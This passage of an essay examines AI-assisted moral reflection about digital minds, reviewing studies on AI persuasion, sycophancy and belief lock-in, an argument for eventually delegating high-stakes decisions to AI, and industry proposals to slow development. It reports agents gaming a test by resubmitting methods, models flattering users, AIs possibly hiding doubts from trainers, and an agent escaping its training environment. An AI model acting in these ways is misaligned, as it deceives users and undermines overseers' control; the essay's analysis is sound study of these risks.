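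Chen and colleagues still needed several precautions. Improvements from training against only one test did not carry over to others. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. A second AI read the agents' code, and the hidden test made it harder to gain from cheating. The researchers warn that their results may not extend to open-ended work that is hard to supervise.

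Philosophy differs mainly in what a hidden test can show. A similar team of agents could train a model to match experts' ratings of philosophical objections, and would probably raise its score within days. Developers could keep some of the ratings secret to check whether the improvement was real, but those ratings would come from the same experts. If the experts were wrong about copied minds, a model that had learned their mistake would pass the hidden test too.

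## When AI help changes the values under examination

Most ways of checking AI philosophy end by comparing the AI's answers with people's own judgement. This comparison is worth little if using the AI has already changed that judgement for bad reasons. The purpose of reflection is to revise values where that seems right, so whether a change of mind is a warning sign depends on what caused it.

Suppose a member of parliament believes that deleting a copied mind is killing, but after a week of using an AI assistant she considers it routine maintenance. Perhaps the assistant showed her that the copies that worried her had run for less than a second and formed no memories. Or perhaps it called them "instances" throughout, gave her nine arguments for allowing deletion and one weak argument against, and praised her whenever she leaned towards allowing it. In either case, she would probably say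 that she had looked into the question and changed her mind.

### How AI could corrupt values

Dai describes two ways AI could corrupt people's values, one of which requires no bad intent. An image classifier that works well on ordinary photographs can fail badly on a slightly altered one. Dai suspects that human values are similar, sensible in familiar situations and almost random elsewhere. A helpful AI could put people in unfamiliar situations just by giving them new powers faster than their moral thinking develops. If a user asked for the strongest possible argument about deletion, the AI might also find one that was wrong but extremely persuasive, because an AI that searches for whatever its user will approve of is in effect also searching for flaws in the user's judgement.

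People could also deliberately use AI to corrupt each other's values. A company that owns digital minds might use its AI to make voters care less about them. Dai thinks the attacker has the advantage, because developers can easily measure whether someone has accepted a view, and they can train AI to do what they can measure. Training AI to protect people is harder, since nobody can say exactly how manipulation differs from useful information. People who are already certain also have an advantage. A voter who is sure that machines feel nothing can tell her AI to block any message that might change her mind. An undecided voter who did the same would block arguments she needs.

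One researcher replied that people can reason explicitly, which should help them notice when their intuitions are failing. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can go wrong in the same direction. Cults and conspiracy theories show that human persuaders can already mislead both.

Another commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong when there is nothing but those values to compare them with. Dai had no definitive answer, but he thought that values with a deep philosophical justification seem less arbitrary than values caused by a cosmic ray hitting someone's brain. *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, a short comment on the problem, adds that the same change can be corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. A more neutral test might be whether people would keep their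 new view after learning exactly how they came to hold it. The member of parliament might well keep hers if it came from learning a fact about the copies, but not if she found out that it came from the nine arguments and the praise.

### Would a cautious, obedient AI be enough?

In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai and Shah discussed whether a corrigible AI would avoid corrupting its users by accident. Shah thought it probably would, because people who care about philosophy already worry about their values drifting. They would tell the AI to be careful, and a corrigible AI would try to comply. He was much less sure about deliberate corruption, but saw it mainly as a problem of incentives that policy might solve.

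Dai doubted that caution would be enough. If AI companies compete for customers, they will have to give careless users what they ask for. If the companies keep control, a few people will hold enormous power, which could corrupt their values in another way. And in a fast-moving world, a cautious AI would have to keep asking its user what to do, but the questions could change the user's values.

Shah suggested that the AI could help its user develop a theory of how values become corrupted, and hold back any risky questions until the theory was ready. Dai thought this would still involve solving hard philosophical problems. Shah admitted that he had no good arguments for his optimism and removed it from the newsletter he was writing. He did offer one reason for it, that over the past few centuries philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than technology has led people's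 values astray. But he acknowledged that if technology had corrupted our ancestors' values, people today would have inherited those values and would not see them as corrupt.

As Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, people can't leave the problem of manipulation for better AI to solve, and an AI can't always avoid manipulating people by asking what they want, because the wording of the question may decide the answer. For example, an assistant could ask a data-centre owner either "Shall I clear 400 unused instances to free some space?" or "Shall I end the lives of 400 minds that want to continue?" If the owner would say yes to the first and no to the second, the assistant's choice of wording decides the outcome. Asking him which wording he prefers doesn't help much, because that question needs wording too. An assistant that didn't predict his answers would still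 influence him, but without knowing in which direction.

Carlsmith notes that some cases, such as brainwashing, are clearly manipulation, while others, such as emotional rhetoric, are less clear. An assistant that plays its owner a recording of a copy begging not to be deleted may be manipulating him or showing him the most important evidence.

### Experiments on persuasion

The largest experiments so far support Dai's view that persuasion is easy to train. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved people's opinions by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect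 remained a month later.

The researchers also trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change it most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one of the leading models. They estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing would add only 1.6 points. An organisation with a modest budget could therefore build a highly persuasive chatbot.

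Models were most persuasive when instructed to provide information, which made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. Appealing to people's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. When told to use information, one model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, which would take a listener over two hours to check at five minutes each. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a parliament that heard such a model's arguments about machine suffering could become more confident and worse informed.

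Most of the political issues were probably familiar to participants. Two smaller experiments tested moral judgements directly. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some answered alone. Others first heard answers that most people would reject, either from a group of actors posing as participants or from recordings presented as an AI. When the AI gave only its answers, people followed it less than they followed the group. When it added a sentence or two of philosophical justification, it influenced them about as much as the group did. The reasons made unpopular answers easier to accept, even though people often ask AI for its reasons so that they can judge its advice.

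*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and others with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The table gives average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, for the 26 people whom the persuasive chatbot pushed in both directions.

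| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| More lenient judgement | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| No persuasion | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time. The comparison ratings started near the middle, so their average would not reveal this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but the sample is small. Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants did not notice the persuasion. This evidence is indirect, since people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still find it convincing.

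### Flattery and the feeling of having thought it through

An AI can also distort reflection by agreeing too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of disputes where members of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

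In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet people trusted flattering models more and were more willing to use them again, so companies have little commercial reason to make their models more critical. In related experiments with invented conflicts, it made no significant difference whether the replies were warm or neutral in tone, or whether people believed they came from an AI or a human.

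*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* describes experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, mainly because the chatbots presented one-sided facts. Yet people saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased.

This is a particular danger for anyone seeking reflective equilibrium. A data-centre owner whose assistant never mentions an awkward case will find that his principles and judgements already fit together, so he may feel he has finished reflecting when he has hardly begun. Careful reasoning might not protect him. United Nations University's *the echo chamber in your pocket* describes a modelling study in which flattery made even an ideally rational user increasingly confident in a false idea.

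### When models and users learn from each other

Developers train new models partly on what people write and prefer, and those models then influence what people write and prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this loop could make a whole population confident in a false belief. Suppose many users tell an AI that they think deletion is probably harmless. The AI learns this view and repeats it to them, and each user takes it as independent support, although it comes partly from what that user said earlier. The users become more confident, and the next model learns from that confidence.

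In the paper's mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate a quantity from noisy evidence. The AI gives people's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and people give the AI's stated confidence a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value. The group will never settle on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and weights of 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the group eventually finds the truth. With weights of 0.11, it is 1.21, and borrowed confidence builds up faster than fresh evidence can correct it. So even fairly sceptical users could end up certain of something false. But real users might give the AI less weight as it draws on more people, and some check facts elsewhere. The model also assumes there is a true answer. If the question about deletion has none, the loop could still make people more certain without giving them new reasons.

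Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI that had learned from them. The group moved close to one extreme on all four topics the researchers tested. All the simulated people ran on the same small language model, so they may have agreed more easily than real people would.

The researchers also looked for the effect in about a year of real chats by 167,062 users, measuring the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion. Variety declined over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three model updates the researchers could study. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence, and they don't know what caused the drops. If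 the effect is real, it will probably work faster when companies update their models more often.

### Losing practice at moral judgement

People who ask AI for moral answers also get less practice at finding their own. Philosophers call the resulting loss of ability moral deskilling. *Deskilling dilemma* applies the idea to doctors, who might become less able to notice when an AI's suggestion conflicts with a patient's values. A member of parliament who had asked an AI to settle every hard case about copied minds could fail to notice when one of its answers was deeply immoral.

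There is little evidence on how much this happens. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that most work on moral deskilling is conceptual, though one classroom study found a modest effect. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* cites several studies in which people who used generative AI more had weaker critical thinking skills. But those people may have used AI more because they already found critical thinking difficult, and the studies were not specifically about moral judgement.

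AI could also give people more practice. An assistant could present a new case about copied minds and ask the user to decide before it gives its own view. The user would still have to exercise judgement, but this would save less time than supplying the answer.

### Training that discourages honest philosophy

Developers might hope to avoid these problems by building AI that is both loyal to people and good at philosophy. Dai has recently argued that training for loyalty may damage the philosophy:

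1. Nobody has settled what values are or whether some moral claims are objectively true, so a competent philosopher should be unsure.
2. On some plausible views, an AI should not always serve people. If there is an objective morality, for example, the AI should perhaps follow it even when people want something else.
3. A philosophically competent AI should therefore have some doubt about whether serving people is right.
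4. Alignment training discourages this doubt, because it could make the AI less obedient, so the training may also suppress or distort the reasoning that leads to it.

Dai suggests that an AI might adopt the view that there are no objective moral truths, because that view fits most easily with serving people. It might say it is uncertain about values in general but never question its own, or it might keep its doubts and learn to hide them. Corrigibility raises a similar problem, because a wise AI would often have to accept correction from people who were wrong. Dai is still unsure how much weight to give the argument.

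One commenter wondered whether developers could avoid the conflict by giving the jobs to different systems. One system would study philosophy without being an agent that applies the results to itself, and others would follow instructions without doing philosophy. The commenter was not sure this would work. People would still have to decide when the instruction-following systems should act on the first system's conclusions.

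The conflict would be unusually direct for questions about digital minds. Developers want AI systems to accept being shut down and replaced, and train them to do so. If a parliament asks such a system whether deleting a digital mind is killing, the system's answer may partly reflect that training. The parliament could not easily tell whether the system had considered the question fairly.

Developers might also train away correct moral conclusions because those conclusions look strange. Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, but he never published it, and it first appeared in full in 1978. If developers in 1785 had trained an AI to win the approval of respectable judges, it would have learned not to produce such an essay. Today, if a model produced the claim that closing a chat window is killing, it would look faulty, and its developers would probably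 correct it. They would usually be right to, because most strange moral conclusions are probably mistakes. But a model that never reaches one can't help people discover that they are badly wrong about something almost everyone accepts.

### Safeguards and the time they cost

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports experiments with 2,582 people in which an AI offered biased suggestions as they wrote about social issues. Their opinions moved towards the AI's, and most did not notice the bias. A warning would be the fastest safeguard, but warning participants before or afterwards made no difference.

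Showing people the strongest arguments on each side would directly counter a one-sided selection of facts. But it would roughly double the reading, and people might dismiss the side that challenges their views as biased. They would still depend on whoever chose the arguments. Two AI systems from different companies could each present one side, though systems trained on similar material might leave out the same objection.

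A parliament could also make its members wait before voting. If they responded like the participants in the UK study, a month's delay would remove around 60% of a conversation's effect. But Teng's participants showed no sign of returning to their old views after two weeks, and waiting could weaken the effect of good arguments as well as bad ones. If a law on digital minds required 12 consecutive consultations, each followed by a month's wait, the waiting would take up one of the parliament's 4 years. Members could work on other questions in the meantime, but not on any that depended on the answer.

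A government could test whether wording was determining the answer by randomly dividing citizens into groups and having the AI describe deletion differently to each. The groups could work simultaneously, so this would cost more money but take little extra time. If support for deletion were 70% in one group and 40% in another, the government would know not to rely on either figure. Comparing citizens who used AI with others who did not would reveal more of the AI's influence, but the government would have to wait for the slower, unaided group to finish.

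Shah's idea of holding back risky questions could cause the longest delay, because the questions most likely to change people's values may be the ones that most need answers. Dai prefers two other approaches. One is to solve metaphilosophy well enough for AI to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones, which could take decades. The other is to have AI work out what idealised versions of its users would think, and use this to undo any corruption later. That would let people move quickly now, but someone would have to decide what counts as an idealised version of a user. Dai also expects that any corruption that occurs before the AI starts doing this would probably remain.

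Keeping a record of earlier views takes much less effort. Before consulting an AI about deletion, each member of parliament could spend an hour writing down what they think, why, and what would change their mind. Comparing the record with their later views would show them how far they had moved and whether they could give a reason that their earlier self would have accepted, though it would not prove that a change was for the worse. The record has to come first because the longer people live with AI, the harder it is to work out what they would have valued without it.

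## What a partial speed-up would still achieve

Safeguards use up some of the time that AI saves, so a parliament that took them seriously might reflect only a few times faster than it could without AI. That would be too slow for some value choices, but it could still be enough for many others that can wait until better AI exists or need only a modest speed-up.

### Which choices can wait for better AI

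Leaving work for later AI often makes sense. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon find new drugs much faster than people can, searching for them by hand today mainly helps patients who fall ill before then. A parliament could likewise leave some questions about digital minds for later. For example, it need not work out yet how a thousand copies of one heir should divide an inheritance if no such copies will exist for ten years.

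Waiting for AI to help doesn't work if the problem arrives first. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a small group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country. More capable AI couldn't help everyone else later, because the group would control it. Similarly, companies might sell minds that can suffer, and AI might not be able to help anyone find out whether they do until years later.

People can sometimes postpone the choice instead. For example, countries could agree that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems for now, which would give them time to work out, with AI's help, how to govern space.

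Some opportunities also close early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many armed drones they build later. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Restrictions on power are easier to agree on before people know who would lose from them. For example, a parliament could restrict the deletion of copied minds fairly easily before anyone owned a million of them.

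Other preparations take years, however good AI becomes. Politicians serve terms of several years, and replacing a company's chief executive can take months or longer, so the decision-makers may be in place well before the decisions arise. They also need time to build background knowledge. A minister who has never thought about personal identity is unlikely to master it in the week before a vote, even with an excellent AI tutor.

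Decision-makers can also be slow to use AI help that already exists. In early 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best models available to the public. Officials may also distrust AI advice or follow only the advice they like, just as they already choose human advisers partly for loyalty.

MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to change their rules and train staff now. They also suggest collecting specialised data and preparing well-defined questions, so that AI becomes useful for these problems sooner. They argue that even a few months' gain could matter when events move fast, because AI could do a great deal of work in that time, or arrive before a problem rather than after it.

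### Three choices with different deadlines

A modest speed-up could still leave enough time to reflect on some decisions. In an invented case, a parliament has 1 year to decide whether companies may delete copied minds, 3 years to decide whether copies may vote, and 10 years to decide who may own resources in space. Each question needs 12 years of ordinary reflection, and the parliament can work on all three in parallel. Without AI, it would miss every deadline. If AI makes the whole process four times faster, each question takes 3 years, which is soon enough for the decisions on voting and space but not for the one on deletion.

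| Choice | Time available | Without AI | Four times faster | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting copies | 1 year | 11 years late | 2 years late | 12 |
| Votes for copies | 3 years | 9 years late | Just in time | 4 |
| Resources in space | 10 years | 2 years late | 7 years early | 1.2 |

Without AI, the parliament misses all three deadlines. With a fourfold speed-up, it meets two of them, and even a 1.2-fold speed-up would be enough for the deadline on space. The fourfold speed-up still misses the deadline on deletion, but by then the parliament has done four years' worth of reflection instead of one. That might be enough to choose a sensible temporary rule.

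If officials spent the first three months arguing about whether they were allowed to use the AI, the parliament would finish its work on the question of votes just over two months late.

The order would matter if the same members had to take the questions one at a time. If they started with the most urgent, they would finish deletion after 3 years, votes after 6 and space after 9, and would meet only the last deadline. If they instead passed a temporary rule on deletion and started with votes, they would meet the deadlines for both votes and space. Knowing early which deadline it will miss would therefore help a parliament decide which question to take first.

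### Help that people can check for themselves

A parliament can get some of these gains without trusting AI's moral judgement. Suppose the drafters of a law classed copied minds as property in clause 4 but allowed them to own property in clause 19. If an AI pointed this out, a clerk could read both clauses and see whether they conflicted. Many factual errors can be checked just as easily. If a company told members that storing a copied mind cost $40 a year, and an AI found storage listed at $4 on the company's own price list, anyone could look at the list.

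The AI doesn't have to be very reliable to help find contradictions. If it reported 20 and 15 of them were mistakes, the staff could check all 20 at five minutes each and find the five real ones in 100 minutes. Any contradiction it missed would leave the parliament no worse off than before, as long as the staff kept looking for problems themselves.

AI could also help members see which choices would be hard to reverse by listing what a later parliament would have to do to undo each draft law, such as restoring data or compensating investors. Members who disagree about whether copies are people could still agree that nobody can restore a mind once a company has erased every backup. A less obvious obstacle is that a law letting companies profit from deletion might create a lobby strong enough to block its repeal. Members would have to decide how far to trust a forecast that this would happen.

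Ruling out the worst options can help even when nobody knows which option is best. If a group had to choose one of ten draft laws and had no idea which two would be disastrous, it would have a 20% chance of picking one of those two. If an AI identified one of them and the group could see the problem from its explanation, the chance would fall to 1 in 9, about 11%. If the AI identified both, the chance would fall to zero, although the group still couldn't rank the other eight.

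People could support some minimum standards for digital minds without agreeing on a full theory of digital rights. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that sentient digital minds should be able to express their interests freely and accurately, and to refuse tasks for good reasons. They also suggest that governments might ban attempts to simulate a living person without consent.

Carlsmith's plan to start with safe AI and less delicate tasks follows a similar order. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he counts experimental safety research among these tasks and, more controversially, much of the work of arguing that a new kind of AI system is safe. With this AI's help, people could then prepare for more delicate questions by building systems that reason more like humans, emulating human brains on computers, or finding a way to rely mainly on ordinary human thinking.

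Under that last option, AI could save time without doing any moral philosophy. It might make sure backups of copied minds worked and nobody erased them by accident while people debated whether a backup preserves the person. Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation, because even an AI that only manages backups has to talk to people.

### How much extra time is worth

Meeting a deadline can depend on gaining a little more time as well as on reflecting faster. In an online exchange with Dai, a supporter of pausing AI at about human level argued that even short delays are valuable. Suppose the value of time grows with its logarithm. Every doubling is then worth the same amount:

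log(12 months) − log(6 months) = log(20 years) − log(10 years) = log 2

If AI would otherwise go from roughly human level to far beyond it in 6 months, stretching this to 12 months would gain as much as stretching 10 years to 20, and would be much easier. The supporter thought the shorter extension was probably worth even more. Research usually has diminishing returns, a fully solved problem leaves nothing more to gain, and a few extra months could keep events from taking people by surprise.

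Dai replied that longer delays might be worth more than this suggests, because a good future may depend on solving several problems. To illustrate, he compared the formula f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) with its fourth power. If x is the delay in years and f is the chance of solving one problem, the fourth power is the chance of solving four independent ones.

| Delay | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
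|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

The second decade of delay adds half as much as the first to the chance of solving a single problem, but slightly more than the first to the chance of solving all four. On this formula, extending a delay from 6 months to 12 raises the chance of solving all four by only about one percentage point, while extending it from 10 years to 20 raises it by 27 points. Dai also thought that a long pause would give time for improvements in human intelligence, and that the last bit of progress could be very valuable if it brought humanity to the point of making a near-optimal decision about AI.

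Which view is more convincing depends largely on how much partial success is worth. Short delays and modest speed-ups look valuable if the parliament would still achieve something important by getting votes and space right but deletion wrong. But if one serious mistake would ruin most of the future, getting two of the three choices right may achieve very little.

Someone asked Dai what he would do with a billion dollars of AI labour if there were no pause. He said that good strategic advice would help a lot, and that he might start by asking a strategically competent AI what else to ask. He also thought AI could plausibly speed up strategy and philosophy much more than science, since neither has to wait for experiments, but he wasn't sure what followed from this. If he is right, the argument stage of reflection could go much faster, though people would still have to decide whether to trust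 the results.

### The case for letting AI decide

Better advice achieves little if people don't act on it. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people would ignore much of the best moral advice, so AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He points out that people who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give away most of their money, rarely change how they live. If AI told people to make large sacrifices for wild animals or digital minds, he expects most would refuse.

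He also thinks the remaining mistakes would be the hardest to correct, because people would already have fixed the ones they didn't mind fixing. A parliament might accept an AI's advice to improve backups but reject its advice to free profitable digital workers. He compares giving humans a veto over wiser AI to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't want people to hand over power yet. He sets conditions that AI systems should meet first:

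- People have strong evidence that the systems are not secretly pursuing other goals.
- The systems are very good at philosophy and want to find the right moral answers, even unpopular ones.
- They remain willing to change their values in response to new arguments, and don't try to lock in their current ones.
- Their preferences are stable and consistent, and change only for good reasons.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions they will make, and far more intelligent than people before they make most of them.
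- They have made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company, and have advised people on important decisions for some time.

His case depends heavily on how good he thinks the best futures could be. He compares a world arranged according to the right values, one arranged as a compromise between reasonable moral views, and an unguided world like today's. He guesses that the compromise has less than 10% of the value of the best world, and that the unguided world has less than 10% of the value of the compromise. The unguided world would then have less than 1% of the value of the best one.

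The gaps are so large because moral theories disagree about what to do with enormous resources. One theory is that people should maximise total well-being, even by creating vast numbers of lives that are barely worth living. Another is that an extra life improves the world only if its well-being is above a certain level. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that the ideal world under the second theory might have only about 1% of the value possible under the first. The ideal world under the first theory might be actively bad under the second.

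On these figures, delegation could be worthwhile even if it usually failed. If it had a 5% chance of producing the best world and otherwise produced a world of no value, it would be worth 5 on average, compared with less than 1 for the unguided world. But if failure were as bad as success is good, delegation would need a slightly better than even chance of success to beat the unguided world. The example of the two moral theories shows that failure could be very bad, because an AI that confidently applied the wrong theory might fill space with lives that should never have existed.

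Bentham's Bulldog's estimates are also guesses, and people who think a flourishing Earth already has most of the value they care about would reject them. Even if his figures are right, ruling out the worst options could matter a great deal. He fears that people might neglect suffering digital minds on a huge scale, and such a world could be far worse than an empty one.

One objection is that delegation would disenfranchise humans. Bentham's Bulldog replies that nearly all future beings will probably be digital, so keeping power with humans would exclude far more beings. He cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, though he doesn't take the number literally. One way he would hand over power is to give digital minds political rights and let their numbers grow. The parliament's choice about votes for copies could therefore also be a choice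 about delegation.

That reply works only if digital minds count morally, which the parliament hasn't settled. Bentham's Bulldog argues that even a small chance is enough because the numbers are so large. If there were a quadrillion digital minds for every human, a 1% chance that they count would give them the expected moral weight of ten trillion beings per human. But there would also be a 99% chance that humans had given up power to systems with no interests of their own.

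Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system while AI decides how to use resources beyond it. He doubts that voting has much value apart from the decisions it leads to, since people already let representatives decide for them and don't let children vote. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and children can vote once they grow up. Ideally, he would give humans a legal way to take power back if they handed it over early, though this would protect them only if the AI systems complied.

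People might also object to deferring to AI about morality, even if the AI were right. An environmentalist may care about forests, not about whatever turns out to be best. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people have reason to want what they would want if they thought more carefully, just as someone about to unknowingly drink poison has reason to put the glass down. He adds that values will change greatly over long periods anyway unless someone locks them in, and that change guided by reflection is better than change without it.

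The comparison with poison doesn't fully answer the objection. The person with the glass already wants to live and only needs to learn a fact. An environmentalist who gave up the forests to make room for happy digital minds would have to abandon something she cared about. Bentham's Bulldog says that if there are no moral facts, AI should instead seek a compromise among the views people would hold after ideal reflection. But nobody could check whether the AI had predicted those views correctly.

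Delegation could also make the AI's mistakes permanent. Bentham's Bulldog answers that leaving humans in charge can be irreversible too, since people have kept harmful institutions going for centuries. That is true, but people who keep power can still hand it over later, when they know more about the AI. After handing it over, they might need the AI's cooperation to get it back.

His argument is much more about whether people should eventually delegate than about when. In the case of the three deadlines, the parliament would struggle to establish within 1 year that an AI met all six conditions, so delegation would probably come too late for the choice about deletion. He also wants people to make decisions with AI advice for a while before they hand over power. They would therefore need a partial speed-up even if he is right that they should eventually delegate.

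It is also unclear whether people would ignore AI's advice. In the political persuasion experiments, conversations of a few minutes changed many people's opinions. But changing an opinion in a survey is much easier than giving up meat or a profitable business, so Bentham's Bulldog could still be right that people would ignore advice that requires sacrifice. It would be worse if they ignored such advice but followed advice that flattered them.

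### How a partial speed-up could do harm

A parliament that reflects faster may overestimate how much it has learned. Suppose a permanent law on deletion would score 1 point if it is right and lose 3 if it is wrong, while a temporary law would score 0 either way. The parliament should then pass the permanent law only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Without AI, the members think they have a 50% chance of being right, so they pass the temporary law. With AI, their chance rises to 60%, but the arguments are so polished that they believe it is 80%. They therefore pass the permanent law and lose 0.6 points on average. This result is worse than the one without AI, even though their judgement improved, because their confidence rose more than their accuracy.

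Unequal access could do harm in another way. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the best AI might be available only to the leaders of AI companies or to influential people in one country. If a company that owned digital minds could work four times faster with AI while officials were barred from using it, the company would produce 12 years' worth of arguments against regulation while the officials did 3 years' work. Wider access would reduce the gap, but it could also give more people dangerous knowledge, such as how to design biological weapons.

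AI may also speed up work on easier questions more than on harder ones, and the harder ones could then be settled by default. AI is better at formal problems than at weighing moral arguments, so the parliament might work out a fair way to count copies' votes before it knew whether copies could suffer. If it gave them votes as soon as the counting rule was ready, the copies could help decide every later question, including whether to take their votes away.

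### Slowing events as well

Slowing events down would multiply the benefit of faster reflection. The parliament would have to reflect twelve times faster to meet its 1-year deadline on deletion. If events ran three times slower, the deadline would move to 3 years, and reflecting four times faster would be enough. But if slowing AI development also reduced AI's help with reflection from a fourfold speed-up to a twofold one, events would have to run six times slower.

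MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways to slow the fastest period. A country with a large lead in AI could use that lead to proceed more carefully, and promise to share the benefits so that others had less reason to race. Governments could require safety tests before release, or give rights to AI systems with a reasonable claim to moral status. These rules would probably need international agreement, because countries that ignored them would otherwise gain an advantage.

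They also suggest improving AI algorithms sooner, so that less room remains for a sudden leap later. This would lower the peak speed of events but make them start earlier. It could help with the choice about space while making the deadline on deletion even tighter.

AI companies have increasingly called for ways to slow down. In June 2026, OpenAI wanted coordinated action that could include slowing frontier development when needed, according to The Decoder. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who thought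 they could not safely slow the race on their own.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds and have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

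OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. If a model always gave the actual next word a probability of one eighth, its perplexity would be 8. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI did not specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

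In September, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of an isolated training environment. The company responded by unilaterally halting work on its strongest models for a time, "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports. Shared limits would reduce the competitive disadvantage for each company, because its rivals would have to wait too.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He thinks the measure is excellent for research because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But he also thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that any complete system of limits would have to address them. The measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of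 training that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company might therefore stay below the limit while its models kept getting better at the work that speeds events up.

Other measures might help a parliament judge how much time it has. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators check its figures. If AI's share of the research rose sharply, a parliament could bring forward its debate on digital minds instead of relying on forecasts that have often underestimated the pace of AI progress.

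None of these proposals makes the next step in AI depend on whether people have thought through their values. A company could pass OpenAI's first threshold by showing that people can monitor its models, even if no country had decided whether those models have interests. Capability limits also wouldn't stop companies from copying and deleting the minds they already run. A parliament that wanted more time to decide whether models have interests would need to restrict deletion directly, for example by making companies keep a backup of every copy until the parliament had decided.
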